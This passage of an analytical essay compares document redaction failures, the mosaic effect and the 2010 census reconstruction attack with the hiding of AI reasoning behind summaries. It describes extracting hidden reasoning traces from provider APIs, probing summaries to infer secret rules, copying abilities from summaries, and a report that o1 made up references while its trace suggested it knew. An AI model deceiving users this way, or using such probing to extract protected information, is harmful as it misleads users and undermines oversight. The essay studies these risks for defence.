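Outsiders could not easily tell a mistaken redaction from a justified one, because the black boxes in Wyatt's sample were not labelled with reasons. Six years earlier, the Department had printed a reason on every redaction in the Mueller report, but this time it promised Congress an explanation later. On 26 February Friedman (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained that the Department was not complying with the Act, which requires a summary of all redactions. By then the Department was letting members of Congress inspect the unredacted files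 at its offices.

### Text left in the file

The Virgin Islands filing shows the crudest technical failure, in which the redacted words are still in the document. A PDF stores a page as a series of drawing instructions. One instruction can place a line of text and a later one can draw a black rectangle over it, which makes the page look redacted without removing the text from the file.

Timothy B. Lee wrote software to look for this fault in 1.8 million US federal court documents and described the results in *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (Freedom to Tinker, 2011). About 2,000 of the documents had redaction boxes, and in 194 of those, roughly one in ten, the text underneath was still there. About 130 of the failures came from commercial lawsuits, where companies had tried to hide things like sales figures. Others exposed medical information or the names of witnesses,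 jurors and one child. Lee thought the courts' full system of roughly 500 million documents probably held tens of thousands of such failures, although the documents he searched were not a random sample.

Twelve years later, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched the same archive, which had grown to about ten million documents, and found 6,541 names under boxes in 710 documents. That is about 0.7 faulty documents per 10,000, compared with 1.1 in Lee's study. The two searches used different software, so the apparent improvement may not be real.

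A failure like this occasionally shows that the redaction was unjustified. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a 2002 consultant's report on racial diversity in the Justice Department. An official had blacked out large parts of it, but the electronic covering accidentally came off, and readers found that the Department's own experts on information policy had hidden passages without good grounds.

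### The size and surroundings of the gap

Even when redacted text is properly deleted, the width of the gap is a clue to what it said. In April 2004 the White House released a secret brief that President Bush had received on 6 August 2001, five weeks before the attacks of 11 September. One sentence said that a member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told "an [redacted] service" about Osama bin Laden's plans. David Naccache, a cryptographer, saw the brief on television and asked Claire Whelan, a doctoral student, to work out the missing word, which she did in under a week.

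*US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo* (Butler, 2004) reports that 1,530 dictionary words, set in the brief's typeface, would fit the gap. Only 346 of them made grammatical sense, and the researchers read through those and cut the list to seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Naccache thought "Egyptian" was the most likely. The surviving word "an" supports this, since "Ugandan" and "Ukrainian" would follow "a".

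Small words like this can be revealing even without measurement. In the released text, reproduced in PBS's *President's Aug. 6, 2001 Briefing* (2004), the previous sentence mentions another unnamed service, but the hidden word follows "a" instead of "an", so the two hidden words must be different.

Naccache accepted that the method would fail on longer gaps. More than two or three missing words in a row leave too many possibilities, and whole missing paragraphs are "impossible to tackle". One intelligence expert worried that rumours about words that merely fitted the gap might cause as much damage as the full text.

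Bland and colleagues tested 11 popular redaction programs and found that two left the redacted text in the file. The others removed the text but left a subtler clue, a gap almost exactly as wide as the missing text. Some also preserved tiny adjustments to the spacing of nearby letters. In files created with Microsoft Word, those adjustments depended partly on the missing letters.

Researchers measured the leaks in bits, each of which halves the list of possible answers. A typical Word document leaked about 13 bits of information about a redacted surname, enough to divide the list by 2^13, or 8,192. That could be enough to identify one employee in a company of 8,000.

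The researchers simulated redactions in newspaper articles and guessed the most common surname that fitted each gap. For documents from Word 2007 to 2016, their guesses were right 81% of the time in Calibri and 59% of the time in Times New Roman.

Results on real documents were much weaker. The researchers found 778 vulnerable redactions in US government records, 711 of them in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. In that group, they narrowed the answer to a single name only three times. The median list of possible names still had 494 entries, and more than half of the redactions matched nothing in their dictionary. But the dictionary was a general list of American names, and someone who already had a dozen suspects in mind would do much better.

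Many of the Epstein documents are in Courier, a typeface in which every letter has the same width, so readers can count the missing characters, as Wyatt warned. Courier is still among the safer typefaces. Bland and colleagues found that it revealed only 2.9 of the 17.2 bits needed to identify a surname from their full list.

Gaps in file numbers also mislead people. The numbers in the first Epstein release count pages, so a three-page file uses up three of them. They run to 9,664, and the release contains 9,659 pages, so hardly anything is missing from the sequence. Wyatt compared the highest number with the 4,085 files released and inferred that at least 5,879 files remained unreleased.

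### Two copies with different redactions

A third kind of leak, which takes no technical skill to exploit, occurs when two reviewers redact the same document differently, since each copy may reveal what the other hides. William Burr and colleagues at the National Security Archive collected examples for years. *Dubious Secrets* (Richelson, Burr and Blanton, 2003) describes a transcript of Henry Kissinger's February 1973 talk with Mao Zedong. The State Department released it in full in 1997. Five years later, another reviewer released a copy with many passages removed, including a note that "Chairman Mao lights his cigar again".

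Other examples involved real military secrets. A White House memo from October 1964 recorded the defense secretary saying that the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons in its "survivable alert force". The State Department published the memo in full in 1998, but in 2002 a presidential library released a copy without that passage. A reader with both copies learns the number and also that some official still considers it sensitive. Richelson and colleagues point out that comparing releases can show exactly which statements reviewers thought worth hiding.

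The National Security Archive later traced four releases of a memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide:

| Year of release | Passage doubting the size of the death toll | Final paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Released | Released |
| 2003 | Released | Removed |
| 2007 | Removed | Released |
| 2012 | Released | Removed |

Even without the 2001 version, anyone with the 2003 and 2007 copies could have assembled the whole memo. The reviewers also gave different grounds, citing national security in 2003 and 2012 and the confidentiality of internal advice in 2007.

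More consistent staffing would help only a little. In another of the Archive's examples, the same White House official reviewed one email twice within weeks, and each time he classified what he removed as Secret.

### Why official guidance has not been enough

In 2005 the American-led military force in Iraq posted a memo about a shooting, with the classified passages blacked out but still readable. That December, the National Security Agency issued instructions to US agencies in *Redacting with Confidence* (2005). The agency listed three common mistakes: covering text instead of deleting it, covering or shrinking images, and forgetting the hidden information a file stores about itself. It told staff to delete the sensitive material from a copy of the original, paste what remained into a new document, and check the result.

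This advice was good on hidden text but weaker on the size of the gap. It allowed staff to fill the space with meaningless characters of the same length, such as a row of Xs, if a deletion would upset the page layout. That preserves the length of the deleted text, which is the clue Naccache and Whelan had used a year earlier. Bland and colleagues also recommend changing the original text, but with a standard replacement such as "REDACTED", whose length doesn't depend on what it replaces.

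Four years after the guidance, the Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers, had a similar breach. Route Fifty's *In wake of TSA breach, a refresher on redacting PDFs* (2009) reports that the White House, the Justice Department and the United Nations had also had such accidents.

These failures recur partly because the person who makes the mistake cannot see it. A black box looks the same on screen whether or not the text beneath it is still in the file, and most people who redact documents are lawyers or clerks with no reason to know how PDFs work. Written guidance helps only those who read and remember it. Lee therefore urged the federal courts to scan every filing automatically before publishing it. This seems the best remedy for text left under boxes, because a computer can detect it easily and the check does not depend on anyone's judgment.

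Badly redacted files also stay in circulation. The Virgin Islands filing went from one case to another and then to the Justice Department's website, and apparently nobody rechecked it.

The leak from letter spacing is harder to stop because the obvious fixes alter the document. To hide a name's length, officials may have to move the surrounding words or redact some of them, which legal rules sometimes forbid. The makers of the two programs that left text in the file fixed the problem after Bland and colleagues contacted them. Microsoft and Adobe acknowledged the spacing problem, but as of 2023 the researchers knew of no change by either company that would substantially protect future redactions.

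The worst of the Epstein failures happened because reviewers missed some of the text they needed to remove. No software fix would have prevented this, since the Department had already learned to remove text so that nobody could recover it. Finding every reference to a person in millions of pages requires knowing all the ways people might refer to her, and often only she and her friends know them.

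### What carries over to reasoning summaries

According to Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), researchers reported in August 2026 that they had recovered hidden reasoning from the encrypted copies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send to customers, and the providers then fixed the vulnerability.

The summariser writes new sentences, so a reasoning summary has no hidden layer containing the omitted text. The fault that Lee counted in court records therefore cannot occur in the summary itself, but the other failures can, in a slightly different form.

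A filter that searches summaries for known phrases can miss a paraphrase, much as a search for full names misses a nickname. Suppose the shop in the kettle example blocks any summary containing "45 days", to protect its secret exception for customers who threaten to dispute a charge. The summariser could still write that the customer "did not qualify for the longer limit", and the filter would miss it.

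Length can also be a clue. Anthropic and Google bill developers for the full trace, so a developer can tell when a one-sentence summary replaces thousands of words of reasoning. The shop's customers don't see the bill, but they can see how long a reply takes. A single delay reveals very little, but if replies were consistently slower when a customer mentioned disputing the charge, someone who tried it many times might suspect a special rule.

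A visible gap also reveals information. Anthropic's "redacted_thinking" blocks help honest developers, but someone probing for secrets can learn which questions trigger them. The marker is probably still worth keeping, because removing it would deceive every honest reader and only inconvenience the few people probing for secrets.

The greatest risk may come from repetition. The Rwanda memo went through four reviewers in about 12 years, whereas a customer could put the same refund request to the shop's assistant four times in a minute. Three summaries might mention only the 30-day policy, and the fourth might add:

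> I also considered whether an extension applied and decided not to offer one.

That one sentence reveals that extensions exist. Even without it, differences between the summaries could show where the summariser was avoiding something. This inference is weaker than one from two copies of the same memo, since the model reasons afresh each time and the summaries may differ only because the traces do.

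A company can remove that last source of clues for any single trace by writing one summary and reusing it for every repeat request, but new requests would still produce new traces. It is more thorough to follow the National Security Agency's rule about deletion and remove the secret before the summariser reads the trace, so that no number of attempts can reveal it. However, if the secret was a reason for the model's decision, the summariser will receive an argument with a missing step and may invent a plausible replacement.

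## Harmless facts that combine: the 2010 census and the mosaic effect

A company that removes a secret from a trace before the summariser reads it can be fairly sure that no summary will quote the secret, but readers may still work it out by combining several summaries. American officials have long cited this danger, known as the mosaic effect, as a reason to withhold information that looks harmless, and judges have usually deferred to them. The US Census Bureau measured the effect using tables it had already published.

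### The mosaic argument in court

The usual starting point is the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without a warrant. The NSA had kept about 1,200 Americans on its watchlists at various times. The plaintiffs wanted it to confirm or deny the interceptions, arguing that a yes or no would not reveal which communication lines it monitored.

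The court called this argument "naive". A foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs would know which line had carried each message. If the NSA admitted having the messages from one line and denied having the others, that government would learn which line to avoid. The judges compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of "seemingly innocuous" pieces. They let the NSA stay silent and said courts owe such secrecy claims "utmost deference".

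In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a Freedom of Information Act request about MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation that had involved 80 institutions. The CIA had named the institutions that did not object but withheld the names of the others. A university's name is hardly a secret in itself, but someone who knew the field could often deduce from it which researcher had worked for the CIA. The Court therefore allowed the agency to withhold such "superficially innocuous information".

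The Court deferred to the CIA's director for two reasons. Unlike judges, he knew "the whole picture", and even explaining why something must stay secret might help a foreign intelligence service. The second reason is troubling because the withholding index that agencies normally have to produce consists of such explanations.

David Pozen, then a law student, traced the theory's history in the Yale Law Journal in 2005 and found that agencies had used it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In one case, a federal appeals court let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings to the public, on reasoning that would apply to even the most harmless hearing. According to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, the judges reasoned that facts mentioned at a hearing could help terrorists evade detection, and that facts not mentioned could show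 them what investigators had yet to discover.

### What the argument asks a judge to accept

Taken step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A fact that reveals nothing alone can reveal a secret when someone combines it with other facts.
2. An adversary has those other facts, or can get them, and knows how to combine them.
3. The agency can see which facts fit together, and a judge cannot.
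4. The judge should therefore accept the agency's prediction that releasing this fact would do harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that harmless facts can combine to reveal something sensitive. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world and controversial only when the government uses it to justify actions such as withholding records. Pozen also considers the theory basically valid.

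Whether a capable adversary exists depends on the case. In *Halkin*, the judges could describe one, a foreign government that knew how its own messages had travelled. But the theory does not require an agency to describe an adversary. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios interview, Pozen said the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". The argument is also almost impossible to rebut, because a requester would have to show that no adversary anywhere could use the fact in some unknown way.

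The claim about judges is the weakest step. An agency that knows how the pieces fit together can show a judge in private. In *Halkin*, the trial judge read secret affidavits and heard an NSA official behind closed doors. Pozen saw no reason why a court that has the pieces should be less able than anyone else to recognise a mosaic.

By 2005, according to the interview, requesters had defeated the mosaic theory in only one Freedom of Information Act case. A reporter named Gerstein had asked how often the FBI used warrants that let it search a place without immediately telling the target. The FBI said that suspects could adapt if they knew the totals. The judge analysed that claim independently, found it too weak and ordered the release. Pozen acknowledged that the government wins most national security cases whatever it argues, so its record with this theory is less damning than it sounds.

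Citizens have since used the mosaic argument against the government, on the grounds that scattered facts can expose a private person as well as an intelligence service. Just Security describes a ruling that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for a month reveals far more than any single journey does.

The mosaic argument can be tested once someone specifies the secret, the other facts an adversary would have, and how the adversary would combine them. AI companies could easily misuse the argument if they don't specify these things, since almost any detail in a reasoning summary might help someone.

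### Three averages and three ages

A small invented example shows how the effect can work with numbers. Ana, Beth and Carl are the only residents of a street. Ana and Beth are women, Beth and Carl own their homes, and Ana and Carl were born abroad. A statistical office never publishes a figure about a single person, but it does publish three averages:

- The two women have an average age of 40.
- The two homeowners have an average age of 50.
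- The two residents born abroad have an average age of 45.

A neighbour who knows who belongs to each group can double each average to get a sum:

Ana + Beth = 80

Beth + Carl = 100

Ana + Carl = 90

With only the first two sums, many answers are possible. Beth could be 30, with Ana at 50 and Carl at 70, or she could be 50, with Ana at 30 and Carl at 50. The third sum leaves only one possibility. The three sums add up to 270, which counts each person twice, so the ages total 135. Subtracting each pair's sum from 135 gives the remaining person's age, so Ana is 35, Beth is 45 and Carl is 55.

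Each average obeyed the office's rule. Releasing the third one exposed everybody, but a clerk who checked it by itself would have found nothing wrong.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau must keep people's answers confidential, but it publishes counts for areas as small as a census block, and some blocks have only one resident. It released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. It protected people's answers mainly by swapping some households with similar ones nearby before making the tables.

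The Census Bureau was much more careful with individual records than with tables. When it published a sample of records without names, it identified only areas with at least 100,000 people. The tables had no such minimum because the Bureau assumed that adding people up into totals protected them.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. All of them were Census Bureau employees or contractors when they did the work. They took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and treated each count as an equation about unknown people. Software then searched for a set of individual records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that satisfied all the equations.

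One block in Alabama had 16 residents. One table showed 4 White and 12 Black residents, another showed no Hispanic residents, and others broke down age and sex by race. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. It includes just one man aged 67 to 69, who is White and not Hispanic. Someone who knew that man's name, address and age could learn his race and ethnicity from the tables.

In the paper's 2025 revision, 91.9% of the rebuilt records nationwide matched a confidential census record when ages were compared in bands, which mostly spanned two to five years for adults. Only 46.6% matched on exact age, because most block tables do not give adults' exact ages.

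The researchers could also calculate how much any other solution might differ from theirs. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are grouped into bands. Anyone can confirm this from public data. The reconstructed records for those blocks must match the file the Bureau used to make the tables, but they may not always match what people told the census, because the Bureau had already swapped some households.

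The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010. They counted a person as re-identified if the match gave the right race and ethnicity for that named person. This worked for 68 million people, or 23.9% of those in the commercial data. When the researchers instead used the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, the share rose to 75.5%. That is close to a worst case, because no outsider would have such accurate data about everyone.

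### How much was chance?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected to an earlier version of these results. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not how many would match by chance.

Ruggles and Van Riper therefore filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with people, drawing their ages and sexes at random from the national population. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. They then assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, which is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure. They also noticed that the Bureau had found more matches on large blocks than on small ones, which is the pattern luck would produce.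 Reconstruction should work best on small blocks.

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, similarly predicted each person's race and ethnicity from the majority on their block. Francis argued that this is an ordinary inference that census data are supposed to allow.

Abowd and colleagues' later results show that the critics were right about the national totals. With the commercial data, guessing the majority race and ethnicity gave the right answer for 76 million people, more than the 68 million from reconstruction. The 23.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of harm. On the matching rate, Abowd and colleagues replied that Ruggles and Van Riper had let several imaginary people match the same real person, which overstates the share of matches due to luck.

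Their main reply was that a correct guess about someone is not necessarily a leak. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone can guess that a particular resident is White and will usually be right, even if she never answered the census. Her confidentiality suffers only if her answer makes the guess more accurate.

The researchers therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from their block's majority and who were the only person of their sex and age band on the block. They kept only blocks where a single set of records fits the census tables, which left about 3.4 million people. The table gives the results for an attacker with the most accurate names and ages. The last two rows show the results when other protections are applied to the same 2010 data.

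| Method of inferring race and ethnicity | People attempted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common answer on the block | 2.42 million | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 2.42 million | 20.2% |
| Rebuild records from the 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Rebuild them after swapping half of all households | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
| Rebuild them after adding random errors, as in 2020 | 0.67 million | 21.8% |

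Luck cannot explain a rise from 20% to 95%. The 95% applies only to the 2.4 million people for whom the attacker found a match, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it applies to all 3.4 million. About 68% of the whole group were correctly identified, which is still a serious failure of protection.

Other critics doubted that an attacker could trust the results. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. This is a fair point about exact adult ages, but when age is measured in bands, no alternative reconstruction could change more than 20.1% of the records, and the records of 97 million people are the same in every reconstruction. Ruggles wrote in an online exchange that an investigator would give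 up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. But the investigator could keep only the blocks with one possible reconstruction.

Ruggles and Van Riper's remaining objection is that the facts at stake are not very sensitive. The Alabama man's neighbours presumably know his race already. Abowd and colleagues answer that race was only an illustration, and that other 2010 tables might expose a same-sex couple, an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows. This is plausible, but they did not carry out those attacks.

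The mosaic effect was real, and much worse for some people than the national averages. A company that tests its reasoning summaries should likewise look at unusual users and secrets separately.

### Why too many accurate answers give everything away

The street example worked because the published averages were exact. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a general limit on how accurate such statistics can safely be.

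Dinur and Nissim studied a database that holds one secret yes or no for each person. Its owner will tell anybody roughly how many people in any chosen group have a yes. They showed that if the owner answers enough of these questions too accurately, an attacker can recover nearly everyone's secret. With n people, errors much smaller than the square root of n are too small to protect them once the attacker can ask somewhat more than n questions. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers that are always within two or three of the truth would eventually expose almost everybody.

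The owner must therefore limit the questions or make the answers less accurate. Abowd (2018), then the Bureau's chief scientist, presented the problem to statisticians in *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*. ACM Queue (2018) explains the remedy, which is to add random errors, called noise, to the published tables.

### Differential privacy

The Bureau based its 2020 system on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release can depend on any one person. Suppose that D and D′ are two databases that are identical except that one contains Ana's record and the other does not. A procedure M takes a database and publishes a result with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible results:

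Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, e is about 2.718, and the Greek letter ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. With ε = 0, nobody's record, including Ana's, has any effect on what the office publishes, so the result is useless. With ε = 0.1, including Ana can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. An office that publishes a count can meet this limit by adding a random number, usually within about 10 or 20 of zero. A smaller ε requires more noise.

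Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. A statistician using it therefore does not have to guess which other facts an attacker might have, as the judges in *Halkin* had to do for a foreign government.

Privacy losses accumulate, however. Suppose the office publishes two results with separate random noise, and their privacy losses are ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of seeing both results is the product of their separate probabilities. Ana's record can change the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the product by at most:

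e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The losses simply add up. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana is in the database, and each release has a privacy loss of 0.1:

| Releases | Total ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest chance the attacker could then assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. More refined calculations give a total that grows more slowly, if the office accepts a tiny chance of exceeding it, but the total still grows with each new answer. Someone who receives the same count 50 times with fresh noise can average the answers to cancel most of the noise. An office can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it, but a different question about the same people still adds to the loss.

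The office therefore sets a total privacy budget and stops publishing statistics, or adds more noise, when the budget runs out. Ruggles and Van Riper warned that the 2020 system would put errors into every statistic below state level and make the census less useful for research. The older method of leaving tables out would have been worse for drawing voting districts. Abowd and colleagues estimated that the 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables used for this. They also acknowledged that someone may find an attack that works on the 2020 system.

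### Many summaries for one user

A company that checks each reasoning summary separately is in the position of the clerk who approved the third average. Suppose the shop in the kettle example has a filter that keeps the 45-day exception out of every summary. A customer who wants to find the shop's rules could make four requests on different orders:

| Days since delivery | Threatens to dispute the charge? | Decision | Summary |
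|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | Declined | "I compared the delivery date with the refund policy." |
| 40 | Yes | Approved | "I reviewed the order and the customer's message." |
| 45 | Yes | Approved | "I reviewed the order and the customer's message." |
| 46 | Yes | Declined | "I compared the delivery date with the refund policy." |

Each summary is harmless on its own, but together with the decisions, the summaries suggest that a threat extends the limit to 45 days. The customer could have guessed this from the decisions alone, so no filter on the summaries could have kept it secret. But the summaries help the customer work it out faster, because they show that the customer's message mattered in the two approvals and give no sign that it mattered in the other decisions.

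A reviewer would have to consider each new summary together with the answers and summaries the same user already has, which requires a log of releases. This would still not stop someone who spreads their questions over many accounts, as Anthropic says its rivals did.

Copying a model's abilities is a larger version of the same problem. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (March 2026) that a model's answers and reasoning summaries can be enough to train a competing model to reason better. No single summary contains the ability being copied, so a reviewer who reads the summaries one at a time has nothing to remove.

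### Where the mathematics stops

The formula behind privacy budgets does not fit most of what a company wants to hide, although it would be convenient to give every user a budget and deduct from it for each summary.

Differential privacy protects what one person adds to a database, but it is designed to let readers learn general facts, such as the racial make-up of Lincoln County. The shop's exception is a general fact that applies to every customer, so removing Ana's order from the records would not hide it. The shop could publish differentially private statistics about its refunds and still reveal the 45-day limit. Differential privacy is better suited to personal data, such as the customer records an agent reads during a task.

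A company could instead treat the whole trace as the record to protect. The formula would then require the probability of any given summary to be almost the same, whatever the model had written in its trace. With a small ε, the summary would be safe, but it could tell the customer hardly anything about why the shop refused the refund, so its material coverage would be close to zero.

Noise also damages sentences more than counts. A researcher can use a population count that may be wrong by 10, as long as the office publishes the usual size of the errors. If a summariser moves the delivery date by a random number of days, the customer receives a false statement about the fact in dispute.

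Nobody can calculate how close a set of summaries comes to revealing a trace. The Census Bureau could prove that only one set of records fitted its tables because each record had a limited number of possible values and each table gave an exact equation. But a trace can contain any sentence, and two readers may draw different conclusions from the same summary. Without a value of ε for each summary, a company can't calculate a total, and counting a user's related requests gives it only a rough warning.

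The Bureau's test is more useful here than the formula, because it compared an attacker who had the tables with one who could only guess. The shop could test its exception in a similar way by giving one group of testers a set of refund decisions with their summaries, giving another group only the decisions, and asking both to work out the rules. If the testers with summaries found the 45-day limit more often, the summaries would be leaking it. If both groups found it equally often, the shop would have to change its decisions or accept that customers will discover the exception.

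## Reasoning summaries compared with the reasoning behind them

Testers could check the shop's summaries for leaks of the 45-day exception without seeing a trace. But somebody has to read the trace to check whether a summary leaves out too much, and outsiders can rarely do that for models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In August 2026, researchers who had obtained some of those hidden traces compared them with the summaries that users see.

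Their comparison covers only information that the summariser drops from the trace, such as the courier's date in the kettle example. A model can also use information without mentioning it in the trace. If the shop's model had declined the refund because of the customer's postcode but had written only about dates, no summariser could have reported the postcode.

### Thirty-three traces from a mathematics competition

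*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), the August paper Willison wrote about, includes a comparison of reasoning traces with their summaries. The traces came from problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a whole number. The researchers kept only traces whose length was within 5% of the length the provider had reported, which left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. AI tools flagged suspicious cases, and the researchers then read every trace alongside its summary.

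On a separate set of programming problems, Claude models' traces were about five times as long as the summaries. Traces contain a lot of repetition, so this does not mean the summaries left out four-fifths of the content. The mathematics problems give a better idea of what the summarisers dropped.

In nine of the 18 Opus traces, Claude stated the answer, apparently from memory, before deriving it. Eight of the nine summaries kept that order, so readers could see that Claude had started from the answer. The ninth summary, for a geometry problem, differed from the trace in one phrase.

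In the problem, a circle of radius 6 with centre A touches a circle of radius 15 from the inside at B. BC is a diameter of the large circle, and D is a point on that circle such that AD is perpendicular to BC. A rectangle EFGH has its corners on the small circle and its side EF perpendicular to BC. Triangles DGF and CHG have equal areas. Contestants must write the rectangle's area as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n.

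Claude's trace opens with "The answer is 293" and continues, "Let me verify by computing." It puts the centre of the large circle at (0, 0), so that B is (15, 0), A is (9, 0), C is (−15, 0) and D is (9, 12). If the rectangle is 2x wide and 2y high, its corners lie on the small circle when:

x² + y² = 36

Triangle DGF has a base of 2x and a height of 12 − y. Triangle CHG has a base of 2y and a height of 24 − x. Their areas are equal when:

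x(12 − y) = y(24 − x)

The xy terms cancel, which leaves x = 2y. Putting that into the circle's equation gives 5y² = 36. The rectangle's area is 4xy, or 8y², which comes to 288/5, and 288 + 5 = 293.

The summary also opens with "The answer is 293", and it reports the same coordinates and equations correctly. But it replaces Claude's "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates". Panfilov and colleagues point out that a reader could now think the calculation produced the answer, when Claude was checking a number it already had.

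This is a very small fault, and the summary's opening line is still a strong clue. The fault doesn't matter to a student who wants to learn the method, but a reader who wants to know whether Claude can solve new geometry problems or only remembers old ones loses the most useful phrase in the trace.

### A lost question mark and a missing solution

Another summary presented a guess as fact. The problem was to find the area of a region in the form a√b and then give a + b. Claude started from the answer 510 and tried to remember the area behind it: "known answer a+b=510 where area=225√3/2? Let me recall." It then calculated the area as 507√3, which confirmed the remembered total (507 + 3 = 510) but not the remembered area.

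The summariser stated as fact a value for the area that Claude had abandoned, then gave the correct value two sentences later. A careful reader would notice that the two values conflict, but could not tell that Claude had put a question mark after one of them. The 2002 white paper on Iraq dropped the words "we judge", with much the same effect.

The worst summary came from OpenAI. In the problem, the letters A to L are paired at random, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. GPT-5.6 Sol worked this out in full. If G comes first in the last word, its partner can be any of the five letters from H to L, and each choice allows 360 pairings. If G comes second, the word must be FG, which allows 120. That makes 1,920 of the 10,395 possible pairings, or 128/693,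 so the required sum of numerator and denominator is 821.

The trace ends with a reminder that the user wanted a step-by-step explanation. The summary, headed "Formulating steps", covers only this last part. It mentions listing words in order and being clear for the user but contains no calculation, so its material coverage is zero for anyone who wants to know how the model reached 821.

Panfilov and colleagues think these faults are to be expected when a weaker model summarises a stronger one's work. That is plausible. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail on an accurate trace because the task is too hard for it. In that study's security tests, a panel of language models struggled even though it could see the reference answer. But the summary without any mathematics could have another explanation,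 because even a highly capable summariser would write much the same thing if it received only the end of the trace.

### How much 33 traces can show

Each of these faults appears only once in a small sample, so nobody can say how common they are. The researchers also had no original traces to check their reconstructions against, and a reconstruction of the right length could still contain a few wrong words. This matters most for the geometry problem, where the finding depends entirely on one phrase, although the rest of that trace agrees closely with the summary.

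Competition mathematics is also an unusual test because it contains no customer records or confidential instructions that a summary would need to omit or describe vaguely. Summaries of refund decisions could easily be worse. Both companies have since released newer models and may have changed their summarisers.

*R3* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, reports a more favourable result. A model shortened reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and human raters gave 84 of the shortened versions an average faithfulness score of 2.8 out of 3. However, the task was easier. The model was told to cut repetition and keep the tone and order of the original, which is closer to editing than to writing a summary for the public. The average could also hide serious failures, since it would still be 2.8 if eight of the 84 versions had scored 1 and the rest 3.

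### What OpenAI has tested

OpenAI has both the traces and the summaries, so it could run a much larger comparison than any outsider. In several of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, it describes testing its summarisers for harmful content.

The earliest check was for o1. OpenAI (2024) trained the summariser to avoid content that its policies forbid, then found that 0.06% of completions had such content in the summary but not in the answer. It also checked for summaries that improperly reproduced training data and found none.

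OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the summariser for those models scored 0.95 on a measure of how often output stays within policy. The 0.06% figure for o1 counted only harmful content that was missing from the answer, so comparing the two does not show that summaries had become less safe. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* describes similar safety tests for a research agent that uses a second model, o3-mini, to summarise its traces.

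These are sensible tests, but a summariser that wrote "I thought carefully about the question" every time would pass all of them.

The o1 card also shows what a test of material coverage could have looked for. OpenAI had a second model check about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers, on artificial prompts, for deception. The second model flagged 0.17% of them. In 43 cases, o1-preview had made something up and its trace suggested that it knew. This mostly happened when users asked for references that the model could not look up. A user about to cite one of those references would very much want to know that it was made up. OpenAI could have checked whether the summaries for those 43 answers disclosed this, but the summariser tests in the card did not cover it.

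Outside experts have also paid more attention to traces than to summaries. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five things that AI companies should report about their models' reasoning, including how readable the traces are and how much harmful behaviour gets past a monitor. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some of the five but not all. None of the five is about the summaries that users read.

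### Whether the trace is a true account

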